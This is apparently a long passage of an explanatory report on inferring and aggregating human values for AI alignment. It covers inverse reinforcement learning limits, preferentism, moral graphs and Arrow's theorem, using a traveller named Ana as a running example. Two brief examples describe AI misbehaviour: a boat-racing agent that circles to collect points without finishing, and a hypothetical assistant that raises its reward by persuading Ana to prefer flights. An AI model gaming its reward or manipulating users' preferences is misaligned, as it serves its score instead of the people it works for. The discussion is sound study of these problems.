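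Testing can't rule out anti-rational Ana either. Suppose the 4-hour, £70 train starts running. Rational Ana takes it because its total cost is lower than the plane's. Anti-rational Ana takes it too, because it gives her a reward of 140, less than the plane's 165. Reversing the planner cancels out reversing the rewards, whatever the options are, so observing her in several environments can resolve the milder ambiguity but not this one. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in *every* situation, so more testing would add no information.

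The same problem arises between explanations that, unlike anti-rationality, are all plausible. Ana flew on 9 trips out of 11. Perhaps she considers emissions every time, counts a kilogram of emissions as a 50p cost, and is a little erratic. Or perhaps she counts a kilogram as £2 but remembers emissions on only 2 of the trips. At £2, the train ranks first, so she takes it whenever she remembers. Both explanations fit her bookings, but they differ on how much her concern for nature affects her choices. A reminder would change little in the first case, but in the second it would put her on the train every time.

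A researcher who was sure that one of these two explanations was right could find out which by showing emissions on the booking page. The test works because the researcher has already ruled out other planners, such as one in which the display makes Ana feel watched and leads her to choose something she doesn't prefer. A wrong assumption about the planner can also make extra data misleading. If Ana forgets about emissions on every trip but the researcher treats her as noisily rational, more bookings will make the researcher's estimate more precise, but it will still be wrong.

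### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle favours the strange accounts of Ana over a sensible one if simplicity is measured by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Ana's choices is 1,000 bits long. No compatible pair of planner and reward function can be much shorter than that, because running the planner on the reward function also reproduces her choices. A pair whose planner ignores rewards comes close to this minimum, since it needs only the 1,000-bit program and a reward function that is zero everywhere. So does a pair that treats Ana as perfectly rational, and therefore never mistaken, with a reward function that gives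 her one point for whatever she actually does and zero for anything else.

A realistic account, in which Ana values nature but sometimes forgets about it, has to reproduce the same choices and also specify which ones were mistakes. If that takes another 200 bits, applying Occam's razor would lead us to reject the realistic account.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, and they give some supporting evidence. Human biases need long descriptions. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the strength of the effect for each product. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, both within and between cultures, and some change their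 minds after hearing an argument. An account of Ana's mistakes would therefore contain information about both Ana and whoever was judging her.

Their result about reversed values doesn't depend on this conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the rewards adds only two minus signs to the true account, however long that account is. So even if the true account of Ana were very simple, we could not use simplicity to distinguish her values from their exact opposites.

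One possible way out is to change the programming language, since the length of a program depends on it. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that in some languages the true account would be extremely short, but to design such a language, someone would already have to know the true account. Considering a program's running time doesn't solve the problem either. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the planner that ignores rewards and the account in which Ana never errs, but not the reversed version of the true account, which divides its complexity between planner and reward function in the same way as the original.

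### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer cannot get these assumptions from the behaviour itself. They compare this to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra premise. People make such assumptions all the time. If a friend burns the toast, we assume he didn't want it burnt. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that because people often agree in these judgements, they must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations.

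A weak assumption, such as "people usually choose what they prefer", may not be enough. It excludes anti-rational Ana, but it leaves open whether the real Ana counts a kilogram as 50p or counts it as £2 and forgets. To call her forgetfulness a mistake, the observer needs a standard, and the definition of a value can supply one. If her values are what she would defend on calm reflection, as Watson holds, then forgetting them when she books is a failure to act on them. If they are simply the preferences that her choices show, then she counts a kilogram as 50p and has forgotten nothing.

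The blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* shows that a change in behaviour is just as ambiguous. It describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which the agent presses a different button. The switch might represent coercive brain surgery, release from annoying social obligations, or a change in which button the agent enjoys pressing. Similarly, if Ana starts taking the train after watching a documentary, we can't tell from her bookings whether the documentary manipulated her, freed her from a habit, or changed what she wants.

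In the comments, one reader objects that a retractable pen also responds to a button, yet nobody tries to work out a pen's preferences. Another suggestion there is that a reward function really applies only to an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the best. For anything else, a reward function is at most a convenient way to summarise behaviour. If people often construct their preferences when asked for them, a reward function may be only a summary of their behaviour too, and there may be no hidden one to find.

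Looking inside the agent could help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls a bet at poker. She has a full house, but Bob has been playing as if his hand were even better. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to charm him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which explanation was right, provided that a variable named "probability of winning" really represented that probability. A human brain doesn't have labelled variables, so inferring values from it requires further assumptions about what its parts represent.

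### Separating preferences from beliefs

Economists have a similar problem, because choices depend on what people believe as well as on what they want. Ana's decision depends on *k* multiplied by the amount of CO2 she thinks the train would save. The saving is worth £65 to her if she values a kilogram at 50p and knows that the train saves 130 kg, or if she values a kilogram at £6.50 but thinks the train saves only 10 kg. She would make the same choices in both cases, whatever the fares and journey times. In the second case, an observer who assumed she knew the true figure would underestimate her concern by a factor of 13.

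The problem gets worse in larger models. With ten possible situations and two actions in each, ten probabilities describe the agent's behaviour, but Rawat and Rust's formula gives 211 unknowns for the preferences, beliefs and patience behind it.

Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. They can then estimate the beliefs from data about the world and treat only the preferences as unknown. Occasionally they can instead assume the preferences and infer the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues studied professional tennis players, who presumably want to win, so they assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and inferred what players believed about the effect of serving in different directions. The reward function is less obvious for someone booking a trip.

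Another approach is to assume that the reward for one action is known. A study of serialised fiction, for example, assumed that readers get a reward of zero once they stop reading. Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are "far from innocuous". A model with a false assumption can still fit existing behaviour perfectly, but its predictions about a new pricing policy may be wrong.

Beliefs can stay hidden even when the observer knows exactly what the agent is trying to achieve. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned precisely how well each one works. It then has to treat patients who also take another drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two sets of beliefs about cause and effect fit everything observed so far:

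| | Success rate of treatment 1 | Success rate of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| Second set of beliefs | 80% | 40% |

The observer cannot tell which treatment the system will choose for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues also prove that in other cases the data rule out some choices, even though they don't reveal all the system's beliefs. An assessor could learn more about Ana, with far less effort, by asking her how much CO2 she thinks the flight emits.

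### People who are still learning

One commenter on the blog post about buttons suggests assuming that people learn, which is a weaker assumption than rationality. In the commenter's example, a small child repeatedly chooses between a cupcake and a cricket. The child eats the cricket the first time and cries, but by the fiftieth time reliably chooses the cupcake. The first choice is weak evidence of what the child likes, but the trend is much better.

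*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) analyzes mathematically what an observer can infer from someone who is learning. In one example, a service recommends films to a user who is still discovering what they like. The service sees which films the user picks but not how much the user enjoys them. What it can infer depends on how the user learns.

The user might be a *no-regret learner*. Regret is the total enjoyment lost by not picking the best option every time, and a no-regret learner's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The service can do well by recommending whatever the user picked last time. If the user's total regret over 100 choices is at most 10 points, and a single bad choice loses at most 1 point, the recommendations lose at most 11 points. But the service can't learn the whole reward function. Someone who settles on thrillers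 may stop watching anything else, so their choices don't show whether they prefer comedies to horror.

The user may instead remain noisily rational while their estimates of their own enjoyment become accurate. Suppose they eventually choose thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and horror 10%. Given the noise level, the service can calculate from these shares how much they like each genre, apart from a constant that it has to fix by assumption. In units of the noise, they like thrillers more than comedies by log(60/30), or about 0.7, and comedies more than horror by log(30/10), or about 1.1. A user who keeps making random mistakes therefore reveals more about their preferences than one who stops making them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of such estimates shrinks over time, but they only conjecture that an observer can also match the user's choice probabilities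 efficiently.

Assuming that people learn is much more realistic than assuming that they start out rational. But it is still a normative assumption, because an observer could also describe the child as getting steadily better at avoiding what it likes. Both models also assume that the learner finds out the reward after each choice. This is reasonable for films and cupcakes, but Ana never sees the effect of her 150 kg of CO2. If she has flown for ten years without changing her habits, this may show that she learned how tiring the train is, not that she weighed the emissions and found them unimportant.

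### Asking for reasons

Another response is to infer values from both people's actions and the justifications they give for them, as *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) proposes. The paper divides the task into identifying which values are relevant to a decision, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining the results for a group. For the second step, it cites Siebert and colleagues, who used a survey of people's choices and reasons to estimate how they rank values, giving priority to the values expressed in the reasons.

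In one example, software estimates the values of Amber, a participant in a public consultation on COVID-19 rules, from what she writes and votes for. It finds that her values are very different from the group's. Its list of values may have left out something that matters to her, it may have misinterpreted her behaviour, or she may not accept that she differs from the group. The software could ask her why she voted for a proposal, show her which values it found in her arguments, and revise its estimate after she replies.

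This would help us choose between the two plausible accounts of Ana's 11 trips. An answer like "I thought about the emissions, but the train takes too long" supports a *k* of 50p, while "I completely forgot" supports the other account. A question about a specific booking is also easier to answer than a general question about how much nature matters to her.

Liscio and colleagues present a research proposal without test results, and their method depends on people giving honest and accurate reasons. Ana may not know why she flew, or she may say "I forgot" because it sounds better than "I didn't care". Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to stated reasons, because speech is also behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce the same words. To treat Ana's explanation as evidence, the assessor has to assume that people usually try to tell the truth about themselves.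 That is also a normative assumption, but it is more modest than assuming that every ticket she buys is the best one for her.

### Learning a value system

The methods so far mostly produce a single reward function, which doesn't show how much each value contributes to an agent's behaviour. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to recover separate weights for named values. They start with a list of relevant values and divide the problem in two.

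They first learn what each value means in practice, which they call its *grounding*. Experts compare pairs of options and say how much better one is than the other for a single value. In their example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city centre or a slightly slower highway:

| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
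| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

On efficiency alone, the city route gets a comparison score of 1/(1 + e^−0.3), or about 0.57, where 0.5 would mean the routes were equally good. On sustainability, it gets about 0.31. The method needs these scores, not just which route is better on each value, because the sizes of the differences determine how the values trade off. A neural network learns from many such comparisons to score options on each value.

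The second part uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that best explain what a particular agent does. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability takes the highway, even though the city route is more efficient. An observer who assumed that the driver always chooses the route that best serves their most important value would wrongly conclude that sustainability came first.

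Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose true weights they knew. In one simulation, firefighters balanced professionalism against "proximity", which means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. With 10,000 comparisons for each value, the method recovered every weight to within about 0.002. The learned value system ranked 99.2–99.6% of 1,000 random pairs of action sequences in the same way as the true one.

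The other simulation used a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, with drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency in different proportions. Here the learned value systems agreed with the true ones on 95.0–99.8% of pairs, but some of the weights were badly wrong. These are four of the ten cases, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency:

| True weights | Learned weights | Agreement on pairs |
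|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The drivers in the first row don't care about sustainability at all, but the method gives it about 15% of the weight. This happens because roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights lead to the same routes. The learned weights reproduced the drivers' routes except in ties, so watching more trips on the same network wouldn't correct the weights.

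The error would matter if the roads or the cars changed. Suppose two new routes are equally comfortable, but one saves a unit of time and the other saves four units of fuel. The drivers in the first row would take the quicker route, since the time is worth 0.67 to them and the fuel is worth nothing. With the learned weights, the time is worth 0.447 and the fuel 4 × 0.148 = 0.592, so the model wrongly predicts that they will take the fuel-saving route. Observing the drivers on these routes would reveal the mistake, so this is the milder kind of ambiguity, which a second environment can resolve.

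The method avoids the more serious kind of problem by assuming that agents choose mainly according to their values, choose rationally, and add up the values with weights that cannot be negative. These conditions exclude anti-rational and indifferent agents. The method also assumes that the list of values is complete enough and that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues built their simulated agents to meet these conditions and estimated the weights from the agents' exact policies instead of a limited sample of trips. The high scores therefore show that the method works when its assumptions are true and data are plentiful. The team has tried a related method on real data about single decisions but has not yet tested this one on real sequences of choices.

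Forgetful Ana would violate the assumption that agents choose according to their values. She overlooks emissions when she books a ticket, so the method would give nature a weight of about zero, however highly she ranks it among her goals. That weight would correctly predict which ticket she books next, as long as nobody reminded her of the emissions.

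## Deciding which values should count, and whose

Suppose an assessor had perfect answers to every question so far. They know that Ana counts an hour as £15 and a kilogram of CO2 as 50p, how often she forgets about emissions, and what she would say about it all when calm. They still couldn't work out which ticket an assistant should book for her, because facts about Ana don't determine what the assistant ought to do.

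### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality move from saying what is to saying what ought to be, without explaining the step. "Ana ranks the plane first, so the assistant ought to book the plane" is an example. The conclusion follows only with another premise, such as "the assistant ought to book whatever Ana ranks first". That premise may be reasonable, but no fact about Ana establishes it. Someone could accept all the facts and still think that the assistant ought to book whatever does the least harm.

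Some philosophers think that certain facts imply obligations. John Searle argued in 1964 that if a man has promised to pay five dollars, it follows that he ought to pay. The usual reply is that this argument relies on the unstated premise that people ought to keep their promises.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that an AI system can't become ethical just by learning from human behaviour, because people's choices and beliefs can be mistaken. Designers who train a system on examples of good conduct still have to decide whose conduct is good, and whether to leave out people who are obviously cruel.

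### Getting used to having little

Preferences can also be a poor guide because people adapt to what they have. In a passage Gabriel quotes, Amartya Sen observes that people who have had few opportunities and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than people who grew up with more.

Imagine two towns of the same size. Northby lost its buses twenty years ago, and its residents have stopped thinking about jobs and friends they can't reach. On average, they would pay £2 a week to get a bus service back. Southby has a bus every hour, and its residents would pay £5 a week to have one every half hour. A council that followed these figures would give the new buses to Southby, which already has a service. Even if the figures are accurate, Northby's is low partly because its residents have gone so long without buses.

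But it would be patronising to discount every preference that has adapted. Some people in Northby may have come to love a quiet town, and they would also offer £2. The council could run buses for a year and ask again, but that would also change what people want, and someone would then have to decide whether the earlier or the later answer should count for more. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference that has adapted to its surroundings need not be any more informed or rational than the one it replaced.

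### What Ana would want on reflection

A popular answer to both problems is to use the preferences people would have if they knew the facts and had thought things through. Lewis's account of value, for example, appeals to what we would value under ideal conditions. The most ambitious version in AI research is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which an AI system acts on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish to be.

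This deals well with simple mistakes. If Ana thought the flight emitted only 30 kg of CO2, few people would object to an assistant that corrected her.

Better information doesn't give everyone better aims. Gabriel notes that, on Hume's view, even a rational and fully informed person can want to hurt themselves or others. Philosophers such as Immanuel Kant and Derek Parfit reply that reason rules out some aims, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass at the expense of health and friends. They disagree about which aims it rules out.

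Reflection may also lead to different conclusions depending on the order in which someone considers the arguments. Suppose Ana starts at 50p a kilogram and dismisses as far-fetched any argument that would move her figure by more than £1. One argument, about people who will have to live in a hotter climate, would put her figure at £1.50. Another, that the plane will leave with or without her, takes 25p off whatever figure she has. If she considers the climate argument first, she accepts both and ends at £1.25. If she considers it second, it would move her from 25p to £1.50, so she dismisses it and stays at 25p.

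| Order in which she hears the arguments | After the first | After the second | Ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future people, then the plane leaving anyway | £1.50 | £1.25 | train |
| The plane leaving anyway, then future people | £0.25 | £0.25 (she rejects the argument) | plane |

She has heard the same two arguments and knows the same facts in both cases. To say which order is better, we would need a view about how she ought to reflect. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) raise the same difficulty about information in *Full-Stack Alignment*, arguing that preferences themselves can't determine what counts as "full information".

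A defender can reply that an assistant should act only on conclusions that a person would reach through every reasonable process of reflection. Yudkowsky's definition includes a condition of this kind. Ana ranks the train above the coach whichever argument she hears first, so the assistant can rule out the coach. But this doesn't settle whether it should book the plane or the train.

Another objection is that nobody can check the result. If an assistant books the train and tells Ana that she would want this after reflecting, she can't prove it wrong, because the Ana who has finished reflecting doesn't exist. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) criticize coherent extrapolated volition for treating people as black boxes and leaving it unclear how a system should work out what they would want.

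The best approach is to idealise a person's values in small steps that can be checked. If an assistant predicts that Ana will change her mind about a flight when she learns its emissions, it can tell her the figure and see whether she does. It can't test a prediction about what she would want after thirty years of reading philosophy, so that prediction deserves much less trust.

### Six things an assistant could follow

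Gabriel lists six possible targets for an AI system: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. These often coincide, but all six can differ in a contrived case.

Ana tells her assistant to book the cheapest ticket to Thursday's meeting. The £40 coach is the cheapest, but it would arrive after the meeting ended. The £60 plane and the £110 train would arrive in time. When she flies, she always pays £25 extra for a flexible ticket. She treats each kilogram of CO2 emitted as a cost of £1.20, but thinks the flight emits 30 kg. She is also recovering from pneumonia and ought to rest, though she would want to go even if she fully understood the risk. She has promised her colleague Ben that he can go in her place.

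| Target | What the assistant does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | books the £40 coach | it is the cheapest ticket |
| Intentions | books the £60 plane | she meant the cheapest ticket that gets her there in time |
| Revealed preferences | books the plane with a flexible ticket for £85 | she has always bought one |
| Ideal preferences | books the £110 train | she would choose it if she knew the flight emits 150 kg |
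| Interests | arranges a video call | it is best for her health |
| Values | reminds her of her promise and offers to book for Ben | she ought to keep her promise |

Gabriel finds problems with every row. A system that follows instructions too literally can be useless or worse. For example, researchers trained an AI agent to score points in a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Intentions can be harmful or misinformed, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) makes the same point about preferences. Revealed preferences include addictions and spite, and they provide little information about emergencies, which people rarely face. An act such as stealing can also be in someone's interest without being permissible.

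Gabriel favours the last row, partly because a moral principle can combine the others. John Stuart Mill held that people should be free to do as they like unless they harm someone else. An assistant that followed a similar principle would normally do what Ana intended, but would speak up for Ben.

This target is difficult because someone has to choose the principles. Gabriel thinks the task is to find a fair way for people who reasonably disagree to choose principles, rather than to discover the true moral theory. This makes the problem more manageable, but the moral question remains because people also disagree about what is fair.

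### The case against preferentism

*Preferentism* is the view that preferences adequately represent human values and that satisfying them is the right aim. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it dominates AI alignment, and they divide it into four claims:

1. People act, roughly, so as to satisfy their preferences.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
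3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
4. An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Their main objection to the first claim is that people construct many of their preferences out of values and reasons, so a model that starts from preferences leaves out what produced them. If an assistant knows only that Ana prefers the train to the plane, it can't tell whether she would like a ferry. It would need to know whether she was avoiding emissions, airports or heights.

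The usual argument for the second claim is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can trade its way into a loss, like the person who switched from music to law and back to a worse career in music. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Thornley and by Petersen on a simple rule that prevents this, under which the agent never accepts an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The person would then refuse the worse musical career because she had already given up a better one. So an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable. Expected utility theory also doesn't explain which preferences are acceptable.

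People's preferences change, and an assistant can influence how. Suppose an assistant books Ana's trips and gets a point for each one that goes as she wanted. Direct flights go to plan 95% of the time, and train journeys with two changes 70% of the time. If Ana prefers the train and the assistant persuades her to want flights instead, its average score per trip rises from 0.70 to 0.95, even though it is no better at booking either.

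Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social role. On their account, a good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best option, gives a person's values priority over a passing request, and doesn't manipulate those values. It may refuse to help someone harm other people. An assistant like this would tell Ana what the flight emits, remind her about Ben, and let her decide.

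They argue that developers already do something similar without describing it that way. When raters compare two chatbot answers, the developer usually asks which is more helpful or less harmful, not which the raters would enjoy more, so the raters' "preferences" are evidence about a standard.

The same preferences can also call for different behaviour in different roles. Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on caring for the whole person and speaking up for patients, while doctors may focus on diagnosis and treatment. A system trained on the average of their judgements might do neither job well.

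But a role can itself be bad. A tobacco salesman may meet every standard of his job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want everyone a system affects to negotiate its standards, so which values count again depends on who takes part.

### Recording reasons as well as rankings

Edelman and colleagues want to replace bare preferences with *thick models of value*, which are structured descriptions of what can count as a value and how values relate to one another, without specifying which values people should hold. One model might exclude anything that is only a means to something else, such as getting rich. In another, a new value might count as an improvement only if it corrects an error or omission in an old one. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to value respect for the listener, which explains when honesty should come first and when tact should.

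They also criticise writing values down as plain text, because the words can be ambiguous. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers.

This is a reasonable criticism, but thick models also require difficult distinctions. Edelman and colleagues want to separate real values from social pressure. Guilty Ana's concern for the climate came from strict parents, but many people learned honesty the same way, so it is hard to say whether her concern is a real value. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

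### The moral graph

One of those examples is the *moral graph* of Klingefjord and colleagues, who tried to collect people's values directly, including which values people regard as wiser than others. They recruited a sample of 500 Americans representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions someone might ask ChatGPT: a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6th.

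A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked participants what the answer should take into account. If they replied with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had attended to. It summarised the result on a "values card", a short list of things to attend to. The team merged cards that expressed the same value, leaving 85.

Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person had become wiser. When a majority agreed that the person had, the team drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished graph had 100 arrows. To find the leading values, the team used PageRank, an algorithm designed for ranking web pages, which gives a value more credit for arrows that come from other highly ranked values.

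Participants liked the process, which took about 15 minutes. Of those who took part, 97% ended up with a values card and 89.1% felt well represented. When the team showed people where their own value had been placed, 89% thought its position was fair. On the abortion question, "informed autonomy" was the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance, though the evidence is only one value in one scenario.

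They also emphasise that the graph contained only one small cycle, in which people's judgements of wisdom went round in a circle. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the 100 arrows cover less than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of 85 values, which left few opportunities for a cycle.

The stories are a more serious problem. The team instructed GPT-4 to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to good writing. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A simple test would be to have GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story in the opposite direction and show it to other participants. If a majority still said the person had become wiser, the arrow would be very weak evidence that one value is wiser than the other.

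The interviews may also hide disagreement. Klingefjord and colleagues publish a transcript in which a participant says that abortion is murder, and the chatbot produces a card about helping users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant objects that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot explains that the card is about conversations with this participant, who then accepts it, but "only with fellow Christians". The card doesn't mention that condition, so a value that many others can endorse has replaced the one the participant was defending.

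Even a perfect moral graph would only record which values most participants consider wiser. Anyone who uses it to guide an AI system must also assume that the system ought to follow those judgements. The graph does have an advantage over an idealised Ana, because people can inspect and dispute each arrow.

### In defence of preferences

Preferentists can reply that most of these criticisms apply to hasty choices, not to preferences properly understood as total evaluations, which already take promises into account. If Ana thinks it over and decides that Ben should go, as she promised, an assistant that satisfies her preference will do the same as one that follows her values. The two assistants would act differently only if she thinks it over and decides to break her promise.

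They can also point out that every alternative gives someone the power to overrule Ana. An official who claims to know her interests may be wrong about them, and has less reason than she does to find out. Relying on her preferences at least leaves the decision with the person who has to live with the result. This argument is strong when the effects fall mainly on Ana, but weaker when they fall on Ben.

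A more technical defence of preferences is that they are a flexible notation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that reward functions can accommodate many of Gabriel's targets and encode any behaviour we want, as long as rewards can depend on what happened earlier. That is true, but it doesn't help us decide which behaviour to encode.

Finally, even the critics accept using preferences for small tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that in narrow settings, such as travel planning, people are usually willing to trade their values off against one another, so a single score is good enough. So they can accept the calculations about Ana's ticket and still object to using the same numbers to make decisions about the rest of her life.

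For groups, preferentists can appeal to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Suppose that each person's preferences, and those of the system that decides for them, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that everyone has the same beliefs about what is likely. Suppose also that whenever everyone prefers one option to another, the system does too. Then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, or a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

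### Three travellers and one booking

Ana, Ben and Cleo have to travel together, so they need a single choice. Each of them adds up costs in the same way but with different rates:

| | An hour | A kilogram of CO2 | Plane | Train | Coach | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £15 | £0.50 | £165 | £240 | £262.50 | plane, train, coach |
| Ben | £20 | £3.00 | £550 | £330 | £395 | train, coach, plane |
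| Cleo | £1 | £0.10 | £77 | £120 | £56.50 | coach, plane, train |

If the three travellers vote on two options at a time, Ana and Cleo choose the plane over the train, Ana and Ben choose the train over the coach, and Ben and Cleo choose the coach over the plane. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each traveller's ranking is consistent.

The outcome then depends on who arranges the votes. If the group first chooses between the plane and the train and then puts the winner against the coach, the coach wins. If it starts with the train and the coach, the plane wins. If it starts with the coach and the plane, the train wins.

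Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this isn't just a defect of majority voting. Take any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a complete and transitive group ranking, whatever those rankings are. We might want the rule to meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
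- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule can meet all three.

Averaging people's rankings, for example, breaks the second condition. Each option comes first once, second once and third once, so all three have an average place of 2. Suppose Ben has a bad experience on a coach and moves it to the bottom of his ranking. The plane's average place improves to 1.67 while the train's stays at 2, so the plane is now ahead of the train, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

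Developers of AI systems often use a rule of this kind, perhaps without realising it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that the standard way of training a model on comparisons from many raters is equivalent to a Borda count, which gives options points based on their place in each person's ranking.

### Averaging weights instead

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. A rule can avoid its conclusion by also using how strongly people feel, if we can compare one person's feelings with another's. The simplest such rule here averages the travellers' rates, which gives £12 for an hour and £1.20 for a kilogram of CO2. At those rates the train costs £230, the coach £238 and the plane £264, so the group takes the train.

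This result depends heavily on Ben's £3. If his real figure were £2, his ranking would be the same, but the group's averages would be £214 for the plane, £223 for the train and £230 for the coach. Ben could therefore move the group from his least favourite option to his favourite by overstating his concern for the climate by £1.

It also depends on measuring everything in pounds. Cleo may count an hour as £1 because she has very little money, not because she enjoys coaches. An average in pounds then gives richer travellers more influence. One correction is to rescale each person's costs so that their best option scores 0 and their worst scores 1. But this assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone, which is unfair to someone who cares a great deal if the others barely mind. The three methods disagree:

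| Method | Plane | Train | Coach | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average place in the rankings | 2 | 2 | 2 | three-way tie |
| Average cost in pounds | £264 | £230 | £238 | train |
| Average cost on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.43 | coach |

Each traveller's values are the same in every row. To choose between the methods, the group has to decide whether strength of feeling should count and how to compare it, which is a question about fairness. Tzeng and Dignum (2025) also describe combining values as a normative problem, not merely an optimisation problem, in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*.

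Averaging is even harder when people mean different things by a value. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, imagine two people who both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership for self-defence and the other wants strict gun control. If the first scores wider gun ownership at +0.8 for security and the second scores it at −0.8, the combined system would put security first and score gun ownership at 0. Its most important value would then give no guidance on the issue both people care about.

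A group may not need a single set of values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) sort people into clusters and learn separate weights for each cluster. They measure how much two people differ by the share of pairs of options they rank differently. Any two of our travellers disagree on two pairs out of three, so there is no natural way to group them. If they could travel separately, an assistant could book three different tickets. But a shared policy, such as a tax on flights, can't be different for each person.

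### Who is missing

All these methods start with a list of people, and the result can depend on who is on it. Paris lets residents vote on how to spend part of the city's budget. According to Abia and colleagues, 137,622 people took part in 2023, or about 6.5% of the population. Some studies suggest that people who take part in such votes tend to be wealthier. A report that "Parisians" prefer a project would describe only those who voted. Abia and colleagues cite work suggesting that a city could correct for this by combining the votes with a model of the whole population's values, but that would help only if the model represented the other 93.5% well.

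Including more people doesn't always protect those with most at stake. If most of the people who label offensive content don't recognise a particular slur, an AI system trained on the majority's labels will learn to treat it as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people the content could hurt, who also tend to know more about its effects. Participation also takes time and organisation, and Li warns that groups with less of either may find it harder to make their values heard.

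Some of those affected aren't users. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether an assistant should consider only its user or other people too. When Ana flies, the others include people who live under the flight path. Gabriel adds future generations and animals, which can't answer surveys or vote.

Leaving out the people who will live with the emissions in 2100 isn't neutral. If the travellers' average of £1.20 a kilogram becomes their company's policy, those people's interests count only as much as Ana, Ben and Cleo happen to care about them. If Ben left the company, the average would fall to 30p, even though the emissions would harm people in 2100 just as much. So an assessor who reports what "people" value should say whom they asked, how they combined the answers, and who had no chance to answer.

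## Testing whether an AI system's preferences follow human values

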